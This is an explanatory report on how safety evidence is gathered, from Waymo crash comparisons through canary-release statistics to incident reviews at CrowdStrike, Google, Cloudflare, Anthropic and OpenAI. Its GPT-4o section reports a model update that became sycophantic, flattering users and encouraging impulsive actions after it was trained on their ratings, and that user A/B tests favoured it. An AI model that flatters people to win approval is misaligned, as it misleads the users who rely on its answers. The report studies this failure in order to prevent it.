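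The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For both Waymo and the benchmark, they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

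An adjustment for unreported crashes works in Waymo's favour. A US government study estimated that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human crash rate to account for them, though they note that the true share may vary from place to place. Without the adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which have no such adjustment, show reductions of 82% and 95%.

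Other objections have more force. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. The average human driver is sometimes drunk or in an old car, so beating the average is a modest standard. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly meets this objection. Compared with human drivers of recent models, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The reduction is also uneven. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. (The counts ignore fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.)

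Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods, and it publishes the data for others to check. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found an advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they count injury crashes rather than police-reportable ones and run through June 2026.

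Quartz (2026) raises two more limits: the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo agrees with the second. It has now driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because that isn't enough driving to detect a difference. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, which is too few to tell whether a lower count comes from a somewhat safer car or from luck.

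### The freeway suspension

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the department calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

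Similar incidents had happened on May 18. The department noted that the pattern had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). If Waymo tested its corrections before it put the cars back on the freeway, as it presumably did, those tests produced a false pass.

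All of this is consistent with the 82% figure. The crash comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It also counts only crashes, so a car that enters a closure and hits nobody is not counted, however close it came to the workers. Waymo can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets and still be unfit to drive through freeway construction.

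Even a freeway crash would barely have changed the average. If a hazard causes 1% of human injury crashes, and robotaxis had ten times as many injury crashes from it as people do, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 72%, which still looks excellent. A regulator responsible for road workers therefore has good reason to act on the specific hazard rather than the average.

This hazard should also be measured per freeway closure encountered rather than per mile. If a fleet has passed 300 closures without entering one, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the chance of entering one at 1% per closure, no matter how many miles the cars drove in between. A fleet that meets 100 closures a week could therefore still enter about one a week.

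The encounters also aren't independent. Three cars entered the same closure, probably because they ran the same software and misread the same layout. A distracted driver who enters a closure doesn't make the next driver more likely to enter it, but a flaw in shared software can make every car repeat the mistake. The count of three therefore overstates the number of separate faults. A developer whose cars have a clean record at a hundred similar closures has also learned less than that number suggests about a closure with a different layout.

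### Old evidence after a change

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and points out that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is fine for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far. Using the pooled data to forecast the next release's safety assumes that the release is at least as safe as the mixture of earlier ones.

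Without that assumption, the mileage count restarts with each release. If a release has driven 20 million miles without a serious injury or a death, the upper limit on the rate of each is 0.15 per million miles. That is below the human benchmark of 0.21 for serious crashes, but about 14 times the national death rate. The company will have replaced the release before it has driven enough miles to show how its death rate compares with the national rate.

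Engineers can avoid testing each new version from scratch by running it and the old version on the same recorded trips and finding where they behave differently. Suppose they differ in 0.1% of miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the new version would double that rate only if it caused an extra crash about every 1,500 miles where the two differ. About 4,500 crash-free miles of that kind would be enough to rule this out, and 4.5 million recorded miles would supply them. Releases can therefore follow one another quickly, without each repeating the whole driving record. The method still depends on the simulator wherever the new version leaves the recorded path, and it can't test situations that the recordings don't contain.

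A new type of road is a bigger change than most software updates because there is no earlier record to compare against. It lies outside the operational design domain, the roads and conditions that developers built the earlier system to handle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that the UN guidelines recommend that developers justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios in which they validated their simulations. Even if millions of miles on city streets show that a car recognises traffic cones, they don't show that it recognises a closed freeway lane at 65 miles an hour in time to leave it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already committed the company to deciding whether it was ready for new environments and operating conditions before deploying in them.

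The suspension sent Waymo's freeway driving back one stage, and the company is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its restrictions only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. A few thousand uneventful freeway miles would be weak evidence of a correction, because most of them would contain no closure. Tests on many closures with different layouts, built on a track and in simulation, would be more useful, including some closures that the engineers who wrote the correction had not seen.

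## How does a canary release work, and how large must it be?

Unlike a simulator, a canary release tests a change on real users of the target deployment, often only 1% of them, and engineers can withdraw the change within minutes. The results can still mislead if the canary is too small, ends too soon, or affects the control group.

### What each stage can exercise

A staging environment lets engineers run nearly all of the code, including parts that customers rarely reach. As Google points out, it is much worse at reproducing the caches, cookies and stored data that build up as people use a live service. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors software updates in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system most often caught updates that broke a contract with another component, and updates that engineers had tested on the latest hardware and software but that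 failed on older versions in the live data centres.

For shadow traffic, Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* recommends tools such as Diffy, which reports where the old and new versions' answers differ. But the copied requests usually exercise only one service. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) explains that Netflix considered shadow traffic for checking its catalogue data but rejected it because replayed requests to the catalogue can't show whether a film then starts playing. Shadow traffic can also distort speed measurements. If both versions share a cache, the old one may have just fetched the data the new one needs, making the new one look faster than it is.

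A canary exercises the whole service, but at 1% of traffic it adds little load to shared resources. Suppose a new version sends three times as many queries to the database. A 1% canary raises the database's load by only 2%. If the database can handle twice its normal load, it will fail when the rollout passes 50%. This is one reason to increase the share gradually. Amazon Web Services' *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends waves of increasing size, each starting with a single server or container.

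If something goes wrong, engineers roll the change back. This is quickest if the old version is still running on its own machines, because engineers then only have to redirect the traffic. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why Meta updates its existing machines in phases instead. Meta's largest service runs on more than 500,000 machines and gets a new version every three hours, so a full second copy would need another 500,000. Either way, a rollback doesn't repair data that the canary has already written, according to the software-architecture site arc42.

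Feature flags let engineers install a new version with a feature turned off, turn it on for a growing share of users, and turn it off again without a rollback, according to AWS. A flag protects only against faults in the feature. If the new version includes a library that uses more memory, the problem starts at installation, so the installation needs its own canary.

### The comparison group

The simplest method is to compare the service before and after the change, but Google warns that time is one of the biggest sources of variation in any metric. For a release on Monday, this method would compare a weekend with a working day. Comparing the canary with the rest of the service at the same time avoids this problem, but the canary's servers have only just started, while servers that have been running for days have full caches and settled memory use.

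*Best practices for configuring canary*, from the guide to the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, therefore recommends a third group, the baseline, which runs the old version on newly started servers. The baseline should have as many servers as the canary and receive the same amount and type of traffic. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe a typical setup with three new servers each for the baseline and the canary, and about 1% of traffic going to the canary. With so few servers, one slow machine can make a good release look bad, even if both groups are newly started.

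### How Kayenta reaches a decision

Kayenta, which Google and Netflix released in 2018, automates the comparison. It collects each metric as a series of values, such as one per minute, from the canary and the baseline. It then applies the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every canary value with every baseline value.

With 60 values in each group, there are 3,600 pairs. If the versions behave alike, the canary's value should be higher in about 1,800 of them. By chance, that count would be above about 2,240 or below about 1,360 only 2% of the time, assuming the values are independent. Because the test uses only the order of the values, one very long delay can't dominate the result.

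Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the remaining conditions for flagging a metric. Kayenta estimates the typical difference between the groups and its 98% confidence interval, and the whole interval must be further from zero than a quarter of the estimate. If the canary is typically 20 milliseconds slower, the lower end of the interval must be above 5 milliseconds. The ratio of the groups' averages must also exceed a limit engineers choose. In one of Spinnaker's examples, latency rises by 23%, above the limit of 20%, but the canary still passes because the data are noisy. A pass can therefore mean there was too little data to detect the harm.

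Kayenta scores each group of metrics by the percentage that pass, then takes a weighted average. Spinnaker suggests three hourly runs, stopping if any run scores below 75 and requiring at least 95 on the last. If there are two equally weighted groups of ten metrics each and only the error rate fails, the groups score 90 and 100, the average is 95, and the release passes. To prevent this, engineers can mark the error rate as critical, so that a large enough rise sets the whole score to zero.

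Missing data can also hide a fault. By default, Kayenta leaves out any metric that has no data, and it fails a canary for missing data only if at least half of the metrics are missing. A canary that has stopped reporting errors can therefore pass unless engineers have made the error metric mandatory.

### The number of requests

Suppose that 0.10% of requests normally fail, and the engineers want to detect a rise to 0.15%. They accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the number of requests needed in each group is approximately

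n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 78,000 requests, with roughly 78 failures expected in the baseline and 118 in the canary. If the service handles 1,000 requests a second and the canary gets 1% of them, the canary needs about 2.2 hours to receive that many. Even then, a release with the higher error rate would pass one time in five.

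The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Canary's error rate | Requests needed per group | Time at 10 requests a second | Extra failures in the canary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours | 165 |
| 0.12% | 431,000 | 12 hours | 86 |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours | 39 |
| 0.20% | 23,500 | 39 minutes | 24 |
| 0.50% | 2,900 | 5 minutes | 12 |

Doubling the canary's share halves the time but leaves the last column unchanged, because the test needs the same number of requests. A larger canary therefore does users no extra harm when a fault is subtle, but it does more harm when a fault is gross, because no monitoring system reacts instantly. Davidovič and Beyer report in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) that Google's central system for judging canaries needs at least five minutes of data. In five minutes, a release that fails 20% of requests would cause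 60,000 failures at full traffic, 3,000 in a 5% canary and 600 in a 1% canary.

Consistent with this arithmetic, Google recommends a small first stage that checks only the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, followed by larger stages that can reveal subtler problems. Engineers can choose the size by starting from how many failures they can tolerate. For example, a 5% canary that fails a fifth of its requests raises the error rate of the whole service by one percentage point.

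The release schedule limits how long a canary can run. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. To collect 78,000 requests in that time, the canary in the example would need 1.8% of traffic.

Comparing the canary with all the rest of the service would lower the number of canary requests needed from 78,000 to about 47,000, because the control's error rate would be known almost exactly. But it would also bring back the difference between new and long-running servers, which more requests won't remove.

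Small services take longer to collect enough requests. At one request a second, a 1% canary would need three months to collect 78,000. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe how CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, handled services that run on only two servers. Adding one canary server and one baseline server gave the canary 25% of the traffic, so the company changed its traffic routing to allow smaller shares. It also added Fisher's exact test, which works better on small samples. If each version receives 100 requests and six fail, all in the canary, there is about a 3% chance that equally good versions would produce a split that uneven. A small service can detect a fault of that size, but not a rise in the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.15%.

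### Users who send many requests

The formula assumes that each request fails or succeeds independently. In practice, one user with an old phone may send 20 requests that all fail for the same reason. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between the outcomes of one user's requests is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the canary needs about 227,000 requests, or 6.3 hours. If a user's requests always fail or succeed together, the canary needs 78,000 users. The factor is also larger when a few users send most of the requests.

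Splitting each user's requests between the versions would reduce this problem, but it could break a purchase halfway through and would prevent engineers from seeing how one version affects a user over time. Netflix's catalogue canary therefore keeps each user in one group for the whole test. Engineers who do this should calculate a failure rate for each user and treat users, not requests, as the observations.

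### Looking at the results early

Testing a canary repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference causes false alarms, as it does in robot trials. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) observed Netflix developers doing this with Kayenta's test, which is valid only if used once. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 canaries identical to their controls and tested each after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. At the 5% level, the Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the simulations, and another standard test in 64.

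Their sequential test raised none. For each group, it calculates what share of observations falls below each possible value, such as the share of films that start within two seconds, and draws an error band around the resulting curve. The bands are wide enough to stay valid throughout the test, so engineers can stop as soon as the two bands separate at any value. After 5,000 observations, a band extends about 4 percentage points either side of the curve, compared with 2 points for a band that is valid for only one look. For an effect near the limit of what a fixed-length test can detect, the sequential test will usually need more data.

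Sequential testing, which checks the data as they arrive, can detect large faults much sooner. In two real canaries at Netflix, it detected slower playback starts after about 65 seconds and a drop in successful starts after 11 seconds, where the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. It also detects changes that an average would hide, such as a release that makes most films start slightly sooner and a few start very late. Engineers choose in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, and pass the release once the confidence bands rule out anything larger.

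For events such as errors, Lindon and colleagues compare the time between one event and the next, which assumes that traffic stays steady. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) instead compares each group's share of the events. If both groups receive the same traffic and have the same error rate, each new error is equally likely to come from either group, even as total traffic changes over the day. If the canary's error rate rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, its share of the errors would rise from 50% to 60%.

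### Many metrics and false alarms

If a canary has 12 independent metrics and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 releases are bad, close to the 5.4% of deployments that fail at Meta, and the canary catches 40 of them. It will also stop about 440 of the 950 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real.

Dividing the 5% among the 12 metrics would reduce the false alarms to at most about 48. Each metric would then need about 137,000 requests per group instead of the 78,000 in the worked example. Google recommends no more than about a dozen metrics, and Davidovič and Beyer found that a few strong metrics usually work much better than many weak ones.

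False alarms also change how engineers behave. Davidovič and Beyer report that some Google engineers ignored a canary failure and released a broken version. Google's system learns which results are normal from past releases, so it eventually stops flagging a fault if engineers keep retrying the bad release. At CloudKitchens, where unreliable metrics were causing unnecessary rollbacks, engineers now sort checks into three tiers. A failed check in the top tier triggers an immediate rollback, one in the middle tier alerts an engineer, and one in the lowest tier is only recorded. Checks move up a tier once they prove reliable.

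### When the canary affects the control

A canary and its control usually share databases, caches and networks. If the canary's queries slow a shared database, both groups slow down. For example, if latency rises from 100 to 150 milliseconds in both, the difference between them is zero and the canary passes. Google therefore recommends checking absolute limits as well. In this example, a limit of 120 milliseconds would have caught the fault.

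Interference can even make a bad release look better than the old one. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which a new version changed the format of shared data. Only the canary could read the new format, so it had the lower error rate. CloudKitchens now also tracks whether whole operations succeed across all the services they involve.

The damage may also appear in a different service. A new version of a website's front end can send requests that overload the back end while the front end's own metrics stay normal. To detect this, Davidovič and Beyer propose a second comparison, between back-end servers that receive the canary's requests and those that receive ordinary ones.

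### Who is in the canary, and for how long

A fault that affects few users is hard to find in an overall average. If a release breaks 5% of requests from one type of television, and that type sends 1% of all requests, the overall error rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, a change that takes 2.2 hours to detect. Engineers who test that type alone need only about 155 requests per group, which arrive in 26 minutes. But if they test every device type separately, they will get more false alarms because they are making many comparisons.

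No analysis will find the fault if the canary contains no such televisions. A canary can also miss a fault that occurs in only one region. One Azure update passed every early stage and then failed in a single region in France because it conflicted with another component there. Monitoring had continued during the rollout, so the fault affected only three customer subscriptions. Many performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at 3 a.m. will miss them.

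Some faults take days to appear. When Azure engineers installed a new network agent in their canary regions, machines began to crash 24 to 72 hours later because the new driver conflicted with old firmware. A three-hour canary would have missed these crashes. Gandalf therefore examines the first hour after an update for sudden faults and a 30-day window for slow ones.

Over 30 days, however, it becomes hard to tell which update caused a fault, because Azure has more than 300 deployments a day. Gandalf checks whether the fault was already occurring before an update, and what share of the machines with the fault had received that update. Without the second check, many more of its alarms were for the wrong update.

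### How many bad releases canaries catch

CloudKitchens' canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases rose by only 28%, so the number blocked per canary release rose by about 42%. Dauginis and Chen credit improvements to the system, but the increase could also have come from engineers writing more bad releases. The company doesn't publish its rate of false rollbacks.

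Over several months in 2018, Azure's Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' software, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. No bad update to these machines caused a major outage. For updates to the services that manage the machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. The paper reports that it caught 99.8% of faults there, but catching 37 faults and missing two is a rate of about 95%. The higher figure seems to be the share of all 1,200 or so decisions in which it did not miss a fault.

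At Meta, 5.4% of deployments fail in their early phases, most of them stopped by automated checks. Developers later reverse or patch 0.92% of the deployments that finish. If all the failed, reversed and patched deployments were bad releases, the checks caught about six in seven.

Google's estimate is less precise. Davidovič and Beyer believe its system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they found it very hard to measure the damage that blocked releases would have done. Teams that don't use the system have noticeably more serious incidents, though they may differ in other ways.

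Engineers can measure part of a canary's false-pass rate directly by injecting faults. Netflix did this after corrupted catalogue data had passed its code canaries, which tested only code changes. Its engineers hid popular titles from the catalogue and sent about 0.2% of global traffic through the test. The canary measured how often viewers managed to start a film, because missing data doesn't always produce an error message. It detected the faults in 2.5 to 4 minutes and blocked the data. The faults were large, producing about ten times as many errors in the canary as in the baseline, so the result doesn't apply to subtle ones. To learn how often a canary misses a rise in the error rate from 0.10% to 0.15%, engineers have to inject a fault of that size and repeat the test enough times to estimate the rate.

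## Which failures have passed through staging and gradual rollout?

A canary catches a fault only if the faulty change goes through it, the fault occurs while it is running, engineers measure the harm, and someone acts on the result. Companies' own incident reports describe failures at each of these points. In two of the three large outages below, engineers had released the faulty code in stages without problems. A file or database entry that reached every machine at once then triggered the fault.

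### Configuration and data that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike, a security company, installs its Falcon sensor program on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor go first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the sensor also downloads files of rules for recognising new attacks. CrowdStrike treated these files as configuration and released them without a staged rollout so that it could respond quickly to threats.

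In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a rule that accepted anything in the last field still worked because the sensor never tried to read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases and a March stress test in the staging environment used rules of this kind. The four rules that CrowdStrike released to customers in March and April were also of this kind.

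On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that did use the 21st field. An automated validator passed the rule because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist and, because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

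CrowdStrike based its decision to release the July rules on the March stress test, the validator and the four earlier releases. The earlier releases provided no evidence about the 21st field, however many computers ran them. CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and added tests that use every field. It also now releases rule files in stages, starting with a canary. A canary alone would probably have caught the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity that the rule monitored.

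Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 also began with code that had passed through a gradual release. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. On May 29, Google added new quota checks and released the code region by region. The faulty part could run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, so it crashed and restarted repeatedly worldwide.

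Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Calendar and Meet. The disruption lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes for one customer, the software-development platform GitLab, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, using a switch they had built in advance. But in one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

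Google believes that staging would have caught the fault if a feature flag had protected the new code. But someone would have had to try a policy with blank fields while the flag was on only for internal projects. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere in the two weeks before such a policy existed, the outage would have happened anyway. Google also plans to copy this kind of data to its regions gradually, with time to detect problems, which would limit the damage even from a fault that nobody thought to test for.

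Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites, had a similar outage on November 18, 2025, while its engineers were gradually changing the permissions in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build a list of features, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to distinguish bots from people. Under the new permissions, the query returned duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than 200. Cloudflare sent each new list to its whole network, where the software that handles customers' traffic crashed when the list exceeded its limit of 200 features.

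The gradual database change also made the fault harder to diagnose. Queries that ran on updated parts of the database produced bad lists while the rest produced good ones, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped flowing for about three hours, in what the company called its worst outage since 2019.

Customers on an older version of the software got no errors, but all their visitors received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away real people. A canary that measured only errors would have missed this.

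Cloudflare's first list of remedies includes checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and adding more switches that can turn a feature off everywhere. It doesn't include releasing the feature list in stages, and Cloudflare stresses that the list must spread quickly because attackers change their tactics. But a canary release can be very short if the fault is severe. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, three independent failures in a row would occur by chance about one time in a billion. A few servers with the bad list would have produced that signal within seconds, so limiting each new list to those servers for one minute would have added little delay.

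On February 27, 2026, Google caused a smaller failure by changing the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Some requests then triggered code that disrupted the filter, according to Google Cloud (2026), and customers had more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google is adding mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

### Worse answers without more errors

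When a language model gives a worse answer, the server still records a successful request. Engineers therefore can't rely on error rates and delays to detect the harm, and need to evaluate the answers.

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

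- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong type of server. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on August 5. After a change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.
- A configuration mistake on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the output of three models, beginning on August 25.
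- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chips, disrupted the step that selects the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then deploys to a small canary group. The company admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A coding agent that writes a wrong line, notices the failed test and corrects it gets full marks in an evaluation that checks only the final code, even though a user would have waited longer.

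An overall average can hide this kind of fault in an evaluation, as it can in a canary. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks on the right type of server and 70% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall success falls by only 0.08 percentage points. By the sample-size formula for canaries, an evaluation would need about 3.9 million tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Even with 16% of requests misrouted, it would need about 10,000 per group. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 290 tasks on each.

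The rate also varied greatly between platforms. In passages quoted on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic reported that about 30% of users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had at least one misrouted message. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which also offers Claude, misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a canary there would almost certainly have missed it.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public record of the incident, credits user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs, which the evaluations had failed to do. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent as feedback.

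Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating user reports. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because checking the token-selection step against a known correct result is much more sensitive than grading whole answers. But the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after that step, so a unit test could have missed it too.

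### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products.

On March 26, Anthropic made a change to Claude Code that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug caused it to keep deleting earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line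 sessions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, the company told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the word limits on April 20.

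The remaining change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays. The tests had correctly measured a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed, but Anthropic misjudged which mattered more to users. It restored the old default on April 7.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It will also release changes gradually if they might reduce intelligence, and have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. Using the public version is sensible, but it might not have revealed the March 26 bug, which Anthropic missed even when testing external versions.

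### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the update had passed. Offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small number who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy.

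The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's A/B tests use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had also trained the model on such ratings. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on the ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in the A/B test, and a larger test would probably have shown even more clearly that people liked its answers.

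Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because the data were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

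OpenAI now intends to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results look good. It is also adding evaluations of sycophancy and considering an extra test phase for volunteers. It doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's unclear how many good updates would be delayed if every such doubt stopped a release. A less disruptive response would be to measure the suspected problem, for example by having both versions answer users who are clearly mistaken and counting how often each one agrees.

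### Which stage could have caught each fault

| Incident | Why the fault got through | What could have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Rule files skipped the gradual release, and no test used the 21st field | A canary for rule files, or a test that used every field |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | The condition never arose during the code release, and policy data skipped gradual release | A staging test with blank policy fields, or gradual copying of the data |
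| Cloudflare, 2025 | The feature list skipped the gradual release | A short canary, or a size check before publication |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | The metrics missed the harm, and OpenAI overruled a warning | An evaluation of sycophancy before release |
| Claude, 2025 | The evaluations missed the harm | Separate comparisons for each type of server |
| Gemini safety filter, 2026 | Some requests triggered a fault; the report doesn't explain why earlier checks missed it | Perhaps a canary that included those requests |
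| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, 2026 | The tests rarely or never created the condition | An end-to-end test of the public version that resumed an idle session |
| Claude Code, shorter answers, 2026 | The evaluations missed the harm | A broader set of evaluations before release |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind a measured loss | A trial that asked users which setting they preferred |

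All but one of the entries in the last column are inferences from the reports. The exception is the broader set of evaluations. Anthropic ran these on the instruction to write shorter answers, and they detected the drop, but only after users had complained.

### How often these stages catch faults

Incident reports can't show how well a stage works, because companies rarely publish reports on faults they stopped. Suppose one company makes 1,000 bad changes a year and its tests catch 99% of them, while another makes 20 and catches half. Each has ten failures to report, although the first company's tests are much better.

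The reports don't show which kinds of change are most dangerous either. Configuration or data changes triggered all three of the large outages above, but this could be because companies make more of them than code changes, or because their canaries stop most faulty code. Companies also choose which failures to publish, and a small drop in answer quality is much easier to overlook than a global crash.

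Microsoft's and Meta's figures imply catch rates of about 95% and six in seven, but they leave out faults that nobody noticed, so the true rates could be lower. The figures also mostly cover crashes, errors and delays in conventional software, and don't show how often an evaluation catches a decline in a language model's answers. None of the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic gives a catch rate.

Anthropic retested one stage, its automated code review, by giving the reviewer the changes that had introduced the deleted-reasoning bug, along with the other code needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on the older Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the newer reviewer raises on good code.

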